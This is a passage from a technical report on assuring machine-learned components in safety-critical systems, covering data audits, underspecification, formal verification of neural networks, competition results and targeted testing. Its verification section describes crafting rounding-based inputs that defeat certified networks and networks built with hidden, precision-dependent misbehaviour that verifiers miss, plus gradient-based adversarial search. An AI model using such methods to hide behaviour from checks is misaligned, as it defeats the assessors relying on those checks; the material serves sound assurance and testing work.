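**Data origin and labels.** Those conditions make 1,728 combinations, and the data are supposed to include every one that can occur. EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into cells in this way and counting the samples in each. Even 100 images per cell would require 172,800 images of stop signs, so an auditor should expect some cells to have few images and ask what the developers did about them. In the York example, the developers found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones, which raises the question of whether the network responds to synthetic rain as it does to real rain. Filling every cell still doesn't guarantee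 complete coverage because, as EASA points out, nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

The example's images were taken in Germany with a different camera from the car's, although the car was meant for British roads. The developers removed signs that British roads do not have and argued that the cameras were comparable. An auditor should ask for the measurements that support this argument.

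Cleaning the data can introduce faults, and EASA lists the removal of supposed outliers as a source of error. For the airport sign detector, a rule that discards over-exposed images would delete many of the approaches into a low sun, so the network would never learn from them. Only the record of cleaning steps would reveal the loss, which is a good reason for EASA to require that every operation between the source and the data set be reproducible.

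**Separation of test data.** For safety-related uses, EASA wants a test set that shares no data points with the data used for training or for comparing candidate models. An auditor should check that the sets share no scenes, as well as no files. If developers randomly divide the images from one taxi run between the training and test sets, no image appears in both, but the test set contains many near-copies of training images, so the measured accuracy is too high. Dividing the data by flight or by airport avoids this.

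Developers can also make a test set less useful by using it repeatedly. When a model does badly, they may change the data or settings and test again, learning a little more about the test images each time. EASA warns that they may then need a new test set. Under AMLAS, the model is not exposed to the verification data until the development team considers it ready for release, and a different group should collect and manage those data.

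**Training and selection.** The AMLAS development log records each decision about the model type, settings and training method, and the reasons for it. In the York example, the developers consider starting from a network already trained for an autonomous truck. This saves time, but the auditor then also needs the truck network's data records, because its training images might include some of the new test images.

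EASA's demand for a numerical limit on the loss of performance belongs to this step. One kind of limit comes from statistical learning theory. Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $d$ the *VC dimension*, roughly the largest number of inputs that models of the chosen type could label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap $G$ between the error rate in training and the error rate in use satisfies

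$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

provided the training examples are independent draws from the conditions of use. Suppose $d$ and $n$ are both one million and $\delta$ is 0.05. The bound is then about 0.83, so a network that misclassifies 1% of its training images might misclassify up to 84% of new ones. Bringing the gap down to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and accepts bounds calculated from a large separate test set for the time being. An auditor who finds a theoretical bound in the file should check whether it excludes anything.

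**Conversion.** Developers train models on powerful computers and then often shrink them to fit the processor in the product. *Pruning* removes parts of the network that contribute little, and *quantisation* stores its numbers with fewer digits. EASA asks developers to assess how such changes affect behaviour or performance. Comparing average accuracy can miss these effects, because two versions that each misclassify 10% of images may fail on entirely different ones and so disagree on 20%. A record that compares outputs image by image would show the disagreement. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that examining software or hardware items separately cannot verify that the installed model matches the trained one, so the comparison has to take place after integration.

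An auditor can test configuration control by asking the developers to trace the model file installed in the product back through conversion, training run, settings and data sets to the original recordings. If they cannot, the other records may describe a different model. The trace has to include the processor and its software, because a change to either may alter the outputs. EASA expects an impact analysis when either changes.

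An audit of a language-model service is likely to cover much less of the development process. A company that runs a billing assistant on a model bought from another firm can show its own prompts, filters and test logs, but usually not the training data or the rejected candidate models. It may be unable to rule out that its test questions were in the training data. It then has to support its reliability claim mostly with evidence about the assistant's behaviour and safeguards.

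### Equally good models that behave differently

Even complete records don't settle everything about a component, because the same training procedure can produce many different models. Paterson and colleagues mention this in passing when they describe developers who train a large number of stop-sign detectors, all different, several of which satisfy the safety requirements on the internal test data.

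Experiments with language and image models have shown how much models trained the same way can differ. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen took the language model BERT and trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only random choices, such as the order of the examples, differed between runs. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on standard held-out data. They were then tested on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

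Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google gave the problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data and gives no reason to prefer one over another. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images but differed much more on images with blur, pixelation or changed contrast. Models that detect eye disease showed the same pattern on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues later looked for the cause and found, in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), that language models trained on the same task fall into distinct clusters. Models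 in one cluster relied mainly on which words appeared, while those in another relied on rules of thumb about sentence structure.

A process audit is therefore evidence about all the models the process could produce, only one of which goes into the product. If developers choose that model by its average score on held-out data, its behaviour in unusual conditions, such as a low sun, depends partly on chance. Testing another model from the same process in those conditions can't replace testing the delivered one.

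EASA's objective on reproducible training needs a stricter reading for the same reason. Developers could consider it met if ten training runs gave the same average accuracy, but an auditor should ask for each run's results under each operating condition. Ten sign detectors might all miss about 10% of images overall, while their miss rates under a low sun range from 15% to 60%. The requirements and data would then not have determined how the network behaves in those conditions, and the developers would need to add a requirement, more data or both. This check is expensive for large models, but it detects a weakness that no inspection of a single training run would show.

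### From a good process to belief in fault-freeness

An audit that finds no gaps can support a belief that the product has no faults, though it does not establish a probability of failure on demand (pfd). Strigini and Povyakalo outline two ways to argue for that belief.

The *track-record argument* is that the same organisation used the same process for a series of similar products, all of which proved fault-free. A simple rule gives an idea of how long the series must be. If the assessor begins with no opinion about how often the process succeeds, and all $k$ earlier products were fault-free, the probability that the next one is fault-free is

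$$\frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

With eight flawless predecessors, the rule gives a 90% probability that the new product is also flawless, and with 98 it gives 99%. The rule assumes that the new product is a typical member of the series, which is never certain. It also assumes that the earlier products really were fault-free, which even a perfect service record can't establish.

Strigini and Povyakalo answer the second difficulty by settling for "quasi-fault-freeness", a pfd so close to zero that it makes little difference over the period of interest. If the assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is at most one in a million, the chance of surviving 10,000 independent demands is at least 89%. Over a million demands, this lower bound falls to about 33%. The approach works for a reactor protection system but helps little with a component in a million cars.

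Learned components rarely have the necessary track record. Most have known errors, so under a strict definition of failure the series contains no successes. Developers also tend to change the data, the type of network and the training method between products, so it is doubtful that the products share a process. Underspecification also weakens the argument, because even an identical process can produce models with different weaknesses. The argument would fit best where a team repeatedly replaces lookup tables with networks and corrects every disagreement, as the German Aerospace Center did for collision avoidance. But there the team checks every table entry anyway, and that check is much stronger evidence than the team's history.

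The *detection-rate argument* is that the checks are known to catch a certain share of faults. Suppose that products of this kind contain $m$ faults on average before checking, that the number varies as it would if faults arose independently (a Poisson distribution), and that the checks catch and remove each fault with probability $c$. The chance that none remain is

$$P_{ff} = e^{-m(1-c)}$$

If a product has five faults on average and checks catch 98% of them, the result is about 90%. With 50 faults, the checks would have to catch 99.8% for the same result. The average number of faults and the share caught both have to come from past products, and Strigini and Povyakalo note that this again assumes someone once knew exactly how many faults a product had.

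It is unclear what to count as a single fault in a trained model, because the number of faults depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between regions of bad behaviour. Retraining to remove one fault may create another.

The argument is easier to apply to a single step, such as labelling. Developers can measure the detection rate of a label review by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. If 1% of a million labels are wrong and the review catches 98% of those, about 200 wrong labels remain, and the chance that none remain is practically zero. The network may learn to ignore 200 scattered errors, but it may learn something false if all 200 concern backlit signs. The measurement is a useful check on data quality, but it does not give a probability of fault-freeness.

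Process evidence has a more modest use as a starting point for testing. *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* (Strigini and Fenton, 1996) illustrates this with two invented development processes and a requirement that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) be no greater than 1 in 10,000.

| | Expected pfd | Chance that the product misses the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre process, before testing | 9 in 100,000 | 21% |
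| Mediocre process, after 10,000 tests without failure | 3 in 100,000 | 5% |
| Improved process, before testing | 3 in 100,000 | 5% |
| Improved process, after 10,000 tests without failure | 2 in 100,000 | 1% |

In this illustration, the better process is worth about as much as 10,000 successful tests. The comparison holds only if the developer has measured the reliability of earlier products of each process. In 1996, Strigini and Fenton knew of only two organisations, an IBM unit in Houston and Hitachi in Japan, that even claimed to have a process so predictable. They found no evidence that a high score on a process maturity scale went with a more reliable product. Developers of learned components who want credit for their process will have to start keeping reliability statistics, including each model's failures in service.

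### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level network

The FAA has accepted an approach to showing compliance for one small neural network. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, makes a function called Recommended Cruise Level that suggests the best altitude to the pilot. The function uses the network in place of a much more demanding calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the function is at Level D, the lowest of the four levels for which DO-178C sets objectives.

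Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate. It also explained how the company had collected and prepared the data and trained the network, including the tools and settings, and presented test results as evidence that the trained network met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle novel questions case by case. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for aircraft equipment. The network had to meet the full requirements even though it was only part of a larger piece of software. The published account does not give the network's error rate, so an outsider can't derive a pfd from the case.

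Collins chose the function because it was easy. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told a conference panel that the function was not a new capability and that the purpose was to test the route to certification (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA still took more than a year.

The low criticality helped, since a poor suggestion leaves the pilot free to choose another altitude. The existing calculation probably helped as much. As with the collision-avoidance networks, engineers can compare the network with a known algorithm. They can also use the algorithm to generate as many correctly labelled examples as they like, without human labellers, and keep fresh ones back for testing. EASA recognises this advantage and allows the test data for such substitutes to come entirely from a high-fidelity model, although it otherwise prefers real data. Generating the data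 removes most of the difficulties with labels and missing conditions, but the auditor still has to check whether the generated inputs cover the flights the aircraft will make and whether the original calculation was right.

The airport sign detector has no such algorithm to imitate, and more critical functions must meet stricter requirements. The draft ED-324/ARP6983 does not cover Level A. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a research report for the FAA by GE engineers, instead applies the Overarching Properties to a learned system at that level.

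## Proving properties of the component's behaviour

However careful the process, developers can only try a finite number of inputs on the network it produces. Formal verification can cover every input in a region at once. An engineer chooses the region $D$ and a set $P$ of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the network $f$ never produces anything else:

$$f(x) \in P \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

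For the airport sign detector, $D$ could contain every image that differs from one photograph of a sign by at most 1% in each pixel's brightness, and $P$ could be the single answer "sign". For a network that advises pilots, $D$ could be a range of distances, angles and speeds.

The verifier searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input that produces an unacceptable output. If it finds one, engineers can run that input through the network to confirm the failure. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. It can also return "unknown".

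*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. A complete verifier always reaches a decision, given enough time. Incomplete verifiers are usually faster because they work with approximations, but they return "unknown" when the approximation is too coarse, which leaves the engineer without a proof. An unsound verifier is worse because it can certify a faulty network.

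### A bound worked by hand

Many of the networks that researchers verify are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to verify on paper:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.6.

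The simplest method carries intervals through the network. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of $h_2$, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the requirement, so the result is "unknown". The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they could reach their maximum together, but $h_1$ reaches 1 only when $x_2$ is 0, and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ is 1.

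Splitting the region at $x_2 = 0.5$ gives a tighter bound. In the lower half, $h_1$ is at most 1 and $h_2$ is at most 0.5. In the upper half, $h_1$ is at most 0.5 and $h_2$ is at most 1. Either way, $y$ is at most 1.5, which proves the requirement. With $k$ equal strips the bound becomes $1 + 1/k$, so five strips would prove a limit of 1.2.

Checking every combination of ReLU states proves that the true maximum is 1, which no finite number of strips can do. If both units output zero, $y$ is 0. If only the first is active, $y = x_1 - x_2$, and if only the second is, $y = x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Neither can exceed 1. If both are active, $x_2$ cancels and $y = 2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1. If the requirement had been 0.9, the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0.3$ would have been a counterexample, because it gives $y = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1$.

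Checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs is a complete method, but a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

Faster tools use better approximations and split only where they must. *Linear bound propagation* replaces each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. When $z$ lies between −1 and 1, for instance, $\max(0, z)$ is never more than $(z+1)/2$. In the example this gives

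$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} \;=\; x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; 1.5$$

without any splitting, because the formulas keep track of $x_2$ and it cancels. If the bound is still too loose, *branch and bound* divides the problem and repeats the calculation on each part. Splitting at $x_2 = 0.5$ then lowers the bound to 4/3.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues showed that verification could work on a realistic component, the networks that researchers had trained to replace the ACAS Xu tables. The networks need less than 3 megabytes of memory, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the tables. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five inputs (the distance to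 the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories. The system sends the aircraft the advisory with the lowest score.

The researchers wrote ten properties, each with exact limits on the inputs. The third concerns an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. One aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other at 960 or more. For these inputs, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. The researchers' verifier, Reluplex, proved this property for all 42 networks they tested it on, in a total of about eight hours.

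Reluplex did so without checking anything like $2^{300}$ combinations. It looks for a counterexample while temporarily allowing some ReLUs to have the wrong output, then repairs them one at a time. It considers a ReLU's two states separately only after repairing that ReLU several times. Often, once it had done this for about a tenth of the ReLUs, the states of all the others were determined.

The researchers ran 171 verification queries across the ten properties. The verifier proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on five. Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 concerned one property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement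 with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare their verification tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 regular sets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI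 coding tool Claude Code.

A problem counts as decided if the verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The winner's total consists of 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and the proportion of proofs varies greatly between kinds of network.

| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties of Katz and colleagues | 139 | 47 | 0 |
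| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box around a sentence's variants | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | Prediction is stable, monotonic or within a set range | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
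| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Progress on ACAS Xu has been fast. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property and failed on four networks. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

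How hard a network is to verify depends on its type and the width of the input region as well as its size. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG-16 but left more than a third of the transformer problems undecided, although the transformers are over a thousand times smaller.

The 94% depends on the mix of problems, so it is not the chance that an engineer's own property will get an answer. Nearly a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence filters, and the people who proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 problems had removed the easy ones. The traffic-sign results are a better warning for anyone building a sign detector. Two of the three networks classified over 95% of German test images correctly, yet no tool proved any robustness property for any of the three.

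The regular problems did not include a language model that writes text. The sentence filters classify numerical codes produced by a separate language model, which the proof does not cover. A company could use such a filter in front of its billing assistant, but the proof would not cover the assistant's answers.

Verifiers can have bugs too. The competition organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Nobody refuted them, but the people who proposed the problems had already removed most of those with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. An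 assessor should therefore ask for confirmation by a second verifier, or for a proof that an independent program can check. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

### Whether the property captures the need

The 35 harmless counterexamples for ACAS Xu came from a property that was stricter than the aircraft needed. A property that is too weak is more dangerous. The third property rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, but a network that advised a turn into the intruder's path would satisfy it. The first property sets an upper limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. The network advises the action with the lowest score, so it could satisfy this property and still advise an unnecessary turn. To prove that the advisories prevent collisions, engineers also need a model of how the aircraft move, which Teuber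 and colleagues included in their analysis of the vertical networks.

For perception, the semantic gap makes it harder to state what the component must do. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, point out that engineers cannot define every way a runway may look in different weather and light, so a verifier has no definition of a runway to check the network against. Researchers usually prove *local robustness* instead, meaning that the label stays the same when an image changes slightly. This property is useful but a poor substitute for correctness, because a detector that outputs "no sign" for every image is perfectly robust even though it misses every sign.

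The sentence filters have a similar problem. Researchers generate variants of a sentence, turn them into lists of 30 numbers and draw a box around the resulting points. The box may contain points that no real sentence produces, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. A customer may also phrase the same question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

In the terms of the Overarching Properties, a proof can support the claim that the component meets its stated requirements, but not the claim that those requirements are right.

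### Whether the deployed arithmetic matches the proof

Most verifiers model a network as calculating with real numbers. But computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the precision and the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

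Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such differences to find failures in networks that a complete verifier had certified as robust. They darkened an image until the verifier's verdict was about to change, then found the variation within the permitted region closest to causing an error. They made random changes to it of at most two ten-millionths of the brightness range, keeping those that brought the network closer to an error, until rounding made it misclassify the image. They repeated this for 64 images and five standard ways of computing the same network on ordinary and graphics processors. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample that the verifier had ruled out. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

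The researchers constructed these images to lie extremely close to the boundary between two classes. Ordinary use would seldom produce one, so they hardly affect the probability of failure on demand (pfd), but they do disprove a claim that no input in the region causes a failure.

An incomplete verifier was less vulnerable in this experiment. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits. Its approximations leave a margin around the boundary, so it proved robustness for none of the darkened images. Jia and Rinard could still fool it when they designed the network themselves.

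Szász and colleagues extended the idea of a malicious designer by building networks whose hidden behaviour depends on the precision or order of operations on the computer that runs them. A proof that such a network behaves well in real-number arithmetic can be correct even though the network misclassifies most inputs on the target computer. All the verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour. More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

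If the supplier is honest, rounding matters mainly for inputs near a boundary, and proving a slightly stronger property than necessary gives some practical protection. Jia and Rinard warn, however, that such a margin guarantees nothing if the verifier ignores rounding. If the supplier is untrusted, the deployed network may differ from the verified one in any way.

A stronger remedy is to include the rounding errors in the proof. The proof then holds only for a particular way of computing the network, so a new processor or software library may invalidate it. Another remedy is to convert the network's values to coarse, fixed steps so that the verifier and the product calculate exactly the same results. Engineers then have to verify the converted network, because a proof about the original does not apply to it.

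### Whether real inputs stay in the proved region

For a network with five numerical inputs, software can compare each input with its limits and switch to another procedure if any falls outside them. This lets a developer use a fault-freeness claim that covers only a region of the inputs. However, the check uses only the values the sensors report. If a faulty sensor gives 2,500 feet for an intruder that is 1,700 feet away, the third ACAS Xu property no longer applies to the network's input, even though the engineers meant the property to address this danger.

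With five inputs, verification can also cover the whole operating range. Dividing each input into ten intervals produces 100,000 boxes that meet without gaps. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and dividing each into two intervals produces about $10^{925}$ boxes. Researchers therefore verify small, separate regions around sampled images.

These regions can be tiny. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a robot's camera that moves or turns slightly in a room, typically by at most 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but a robot crossing the room leaves each region almost at once. The same would happen to an aircraft taxiing towards a sign, because each new frame will generally lie outside the region around the previous one.

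A proof about one region of inputs does not establish how the network behaves outside it. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary input points on an ACAS Xu network. At three of them, the advisory stayed the same when each input value changed by up to 0.1. At the other two, it was stable for changes of up to 0.025, but a change of no more than 0.05 could alter it.

If a verifier proves the sign detector robust around each of 10,000 photographs, none of them taken into a low sun, the network may still miss every backlit sign. Adding another 10,000 photographs would still leave gaps between the verified regions. A single failure in a gap would refute a claim of fault-freeness, so proofs around sampled images cannot establish that claim. However, the share of images around which the network is proved robust can contribute to an estimate of the pfd if assessors weight the images by how often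 they occur in use.

The share of inputs for which a property can be proved may be modest even when a network is trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network, which classified 83.5% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The verifier proved that 66.0% would keep their correct label if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. When the same design was trained for changes of 8/255, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the proved share to 35.5%. Training a component for proofs that cover larger changes may therefore make it fail more often.

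*Global robustness* would avoid the gaps. Katz and colleagues define it by comparing two copies of a network and requiring similar outputs for every pair of similar inputs. They could prove it only for small networks, and a proof would still show only that the outputs change gradually, not that they are right.

Another approach describes the scene with a few numbers instead of verifying separate images. One set of competition problems uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Researchers joined it to a second network that generates the images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, so a proof can cover whole ranges of positions and headings. The competition winner proved 59 of the 60 properties, each of which bounds the difference between the controller's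 output and a simpler formula. How well these proofs apply to a real aircraft depends on how closely the generated images match what its camera will see, and they do not cover a low sun, for example, if the generator never produces one.

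## Searching for failures with targeted tests

Proofs around sampled images leave gaps, and many large networks cannot be verified by proof at all. Engineers can still search for inputs on which the component fails, in order to find and remove the underlying faults, usually by retraining. Zhao calls this debug testing.

### Choosing inputs that are likely to cause failures

Testers can start with conditions they already suspect will cause failures. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, describe CV-HAZOP, a technique that makes this more systematic. The tester combines a property of the scene or camera with a guide word and considers what could go wrong. For instance, "light source intensity" and "more" suggest over-exposed objects. For the airport sign detector, this would lead the tester to collect examples of approaches into a low sun.

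New images need labels, which take time to produce. Testers can avoid much of this work by changing existing inputs in ways that should not alter the right answer, an approach called *metamorphic testing*. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two examples from driving. DeepTest alters road images and checks the steering angle that a network outputs, and DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow. A tester of the billing assistant could reword a customer's question and check that the amount owed stays the same. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older language model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

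The tester has to make sure the right answer is unchanged, since thick enough fog will hide a sign from anyone. Another way to test without labels is to give the same input to several networks trained for the same task. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but this method misses any mistake they all make.

A program can also search for a harmful change automatically. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label, $h$ the network and $L$ a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The program looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the answer as wrong as possible:

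$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

A common method, projected gradient descent, starts with a small random change to the image. It calculates how each pixel affects $L$, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases $L$, and cuts back any change larger than $\varepsilon$. It repeats these steps until the network gives a wrong answer or time runs out. A changed image that causes a wrong answer is called an *adversarial example*.

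A verifier examines the same kind of region when it tries to prove local robustness. The search is much faster than verification and works on much larger networks, but a failure may still exist even if the search finds nothing. The search also needs access to the network's internal calculations, which a company that rents a language model from another firm usually does not have. Ordinary use may never produce the images the search finds, so Sahu and Carlan tell engineers to check whether such images could occur in the intended operating conditions.

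### Stop signs in snow and railway tracks in fog

Sahu and Carlan combine several of these techniques in a four-step method adapted from software testing. The tester first chooses a measure of data quality and identifies the kind of defect it could reveal, such as a missing weather condition. If the test data score too low on that measure, the tester adds new images. The tester then runs the component on the new images and checks for a drop in performance, which would indicate a weakness. Finally, the tester repeats the process with another measure, because no single measure covers every kind of defect.

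The researchers tried the method on a network that recognises stop signs, using a public collection of German traffic signs. The network missed 3.33% of stop signs in the original test images, none of which showed snow, and 32.6% after the researchers added artificial snow. They also used an iterative gradient search to make other images look like stop signs to the network, which succeeded 25.82% of the time.

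Their other network labels each pixel in the view from a train or tram to show where the track is. They scored it by dividing the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two cover, averaged over object types. The score was 57.68% on 1,000 test images. It fell to 43.87% with artificial fog and to below 5% with random noise imitating a poor sensor.

Before adding the fog, the researchers had checked which pairs of labels appeared together in the test data. They found 712 of the 714 possible pairs, or 99.7%. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the absence of fog could not lower the figure. An assessor given such a figure should first check which conditions were counted.

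Judging new tests by how far performance drops rewards difficulty whether or not the images are realistic. A set of black images labelled "stop sign" would score extremely well. In one trial, the researchers altered images to produce combinations of internal activity that the original tests had not, and the network missed 98.33% of the signs. Before calling that a fault, an engineer would have to check that a person could still recognise the signs. Sahu and Carlan say that testers should consider how likely a suggested condition is in real life, and that their method is meant for newly collected data. They used artificial snow and fog because they lacked the resources to collect real examples, so their results give good reason to test in real snow and fog but do not measure performance there.

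### Humanity's First Exam

Targeted tests for language models can use questions that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 of them, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one model in a trial group got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names or layout.

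The researchers asked 18 models each question six times. They calculated the usual single-try accuracy and a stricter score, the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. If a model gives $c_j$ correct answers in six attempts at question $j$, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

where each factor is the chance that four answers picked from the six are all correct. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family. Its single-try accuracy is 96%, but its family score is only 33%, because just 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers to the affected question avoid the mistake.

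The five best models had single-try accuracies of 96% to 98%, while their family scores averaged 85.8%. The last column of the table shows what the family score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Single-try accuracy | Family score | Score if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
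| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The real scores are higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra gets nearly every question either right every time or wrong every time. A repeatable failure points to a fault that developers can investigate. Across all the models, only about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest came from questions it got right on some attempts but not others. A tester who tries each question once will miss many of these intermittent failures.

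Passing one question is also weak evidence about its variants. When one of the 12 best models failed within a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models often failed on the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A company that uses a second model to check the first should not assume that their mistakes are independent.

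About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. Targeted testing should produce this kind of diagnosis, because developers can use it to decide where to work.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the questions to expose weaknesses, so the scores do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the researchers did not choose questions that those models had failed. The set is still much harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be.

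### Why a count of faults is not a failure rate

The number of faults fixed after a targeted campaign is a misleading measure of progress, because some faults cause failures far less often than others. Adams found such rare faults in IBM software. Suppose a team knows of 100 faults that each surface once in 5,000 years and one that surfaces every five years. Fixing the 100 rare faults would remove 99% of the known faults but prevent only 9% of the resulting failures (0.02 of 0.22 a year).

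Rare faults still matter when many copies of a product are in use. If a million cars each have a fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average, it will cause about 200 failures a year across all the cars. But a fault that causes a failure every five years would cause 200,000, so the developers should still fix that one first.

The same reasoning applies to the stop-sign network. If real snow affects it as much as the artificial snow did, and 2% of stop-sign images contain snow, the network would miss about 3.9% of signs overall, compared with 3.33% without snow. If 30% of the images contain snow, it would miss about 12%. The targeted test measures the miss rate in snow but not how often snow occurs, and testers need that frequency to reweight the results and estimate an overall failure rate.

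### Measuring how thorough the tests are

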